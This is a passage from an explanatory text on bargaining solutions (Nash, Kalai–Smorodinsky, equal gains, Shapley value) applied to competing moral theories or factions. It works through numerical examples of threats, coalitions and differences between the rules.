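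A believable threat works by changing the disagreement point. Suppose the welfarists can commit to sabotage if talks with the ecologists fail. The sabotage would reduce the ecologists' expected utility without a deal from 80 to 60, but also the welfarists' own from 20 to 15. With the welfarists' utility listed first, the Nash solution moves from (33.3, 88.9) to about (41.9, 82.5). The welfarists gain 8.5 without ever carrying out the threat.

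A threat can improve the welfarists' deal even if it would hurt them more than the ecologists. At the original solution, the ecologists' gain is two thirds of the welfarists' gain. If both disagreement utilities fall in that ratio, the solution doesn't change. The welfarists therefore get a better deal from any threat that lowers the ecologists' disagreement utility by more than two thirds of the drop in the welfarists' own. Both factions would then have a reason to prepare ways of hurting each other.

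A party can also be in a weak position without anyone threatening it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can determine the outcome if failure to agree would be far worse for its rival. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores option A at 1, option B at 0 and disagreement at −1,000. A theory with 1% credence scores B at 1, A at 0 and disagreement at −1. With credences as exponents, the Nash solution is B, because the first theory gains so much from either option that the choice between them barely changes its contribution to the product. Bargaining can therefore produce a form of fanaticism, even though multiplying all of one theory's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the solution.

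Fixed weights protect a sum from this kind of pressure, because the sum does not depend on what each side would get if talks failed. For the same reason, a faction may get less from the sum than it could by fighting. A compromise that both sides will accept has to take account of their alternatives, which gives each side a reason to make the other's alternative worse.

Repeated dealings may restrain a stronger moral theory from overpowering a weaker one. Plant argues that the stronger theory would usually do better to cooperate than to force its way on a small matter, since it may later benefit from the weaker theory's resources. This argument is less helpful when theories compete once for permanent control, because the loser has nothing to offer afterwards.

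Kıbrıs reports a broader criticism that Nash's approach treats two negotiations as identical whenever their feasible utilities and disagreement points match. If they match, the solution is the same whether a party is selling its own land or demanding payment not to burn someone else's crops. A faction that cares about rights will want to know which of these is happening before it calls the result a fair compromise.

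### Other solutions, and more than two parties

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a set of four axioms different from Nash's leads to a different unique solution. This solution uses each party's *aspiration*, the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Both parties receive the same fraction of their possible gain, measured from disagreement to aspiration.

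Suppose two parties divide 10 units, each has linear utility, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (5, 5). Now suppose the second party can use at most 5 units. The Nash solution stays at (5, 5), because that outcome is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.67, 3.33), so that each party gets two thirds of the most it could get. The dispute over Nash's fourth axiom is about whether the second party should lose from a limit that still allows its original share.

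Another rule, proposed by Kalai, can give both parties equal gains. As Kaczmarek and colleagues note, it is not scale-invariant, so it again requires a common scale. The table applies these rules to the ecologists and welfarists, with the original disagreement point and no sabotage.

| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 20 | 80 |
| Power-weighted sum | 12.5 | 98.4 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 |
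| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 |

The three bargaining rules give nearly the same outcome here, so the factions would have little to gain by arguing over which to use. Switching from the power-weighted sum to any of them changes the outcome much more. But that depends on the shape of this frontier, and the gap between bargaining rules can be large, as in the division of 10 units.

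When three or more parties bargain, some of them may do better by making their own deal without the rest. Suppose factions A, B and C can gain a total of 90 by cooperating. A and B could gain 72 without C, and A and C could gain 72 without B. B and C could gain nothing without A, and no faction could gain anything alone. If the factions can transfer utility freely, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 30. A and B would then have 60 between them, so they would do better to leave C out and share 72.

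The *Shapley value* takes such groups into account. If the factions join one at a time in a random order, each faction's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on arrival. A adds 0 if it comes first, 72 if it comes second and 90 if it comes last, an average of 54. B and C average 18 each. No pair can do better on its own, since A and either of the others already get 72 between them. A weighted sum of utilities does not reflect what smaller groups could achieve unless someone builds that into the weights.

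Tomasik notes that the Shapley value applies when parties can transfer utility to each other without loss. The ecologists and welfarists cannot do that, because their frontier is curved. For cases where several parties cannot transfer utility this way, he points to proposals by Harsanyi, by Shapley, and by Maschler and Owen, which can divide the same gains differently. *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart, 2004) compares all three in one simple example.

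Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) give some reason to prefer Maschler and Owen's proposal. They describe a bargaining procedure that leads to the Nash solution when smaller groups can achieve nothing by themselves, to the Shapley value when utility is transferable, and to Maschler and Owen's solution in general. But Rasmusen reports that there is no standard model of how more than two parties actually negotiate. Tomasik suggests that one of the proposals might eventually emerge as the natural one for everyone to settle on. Factions may therefore have to agree on a bargaining rule before they can use one.
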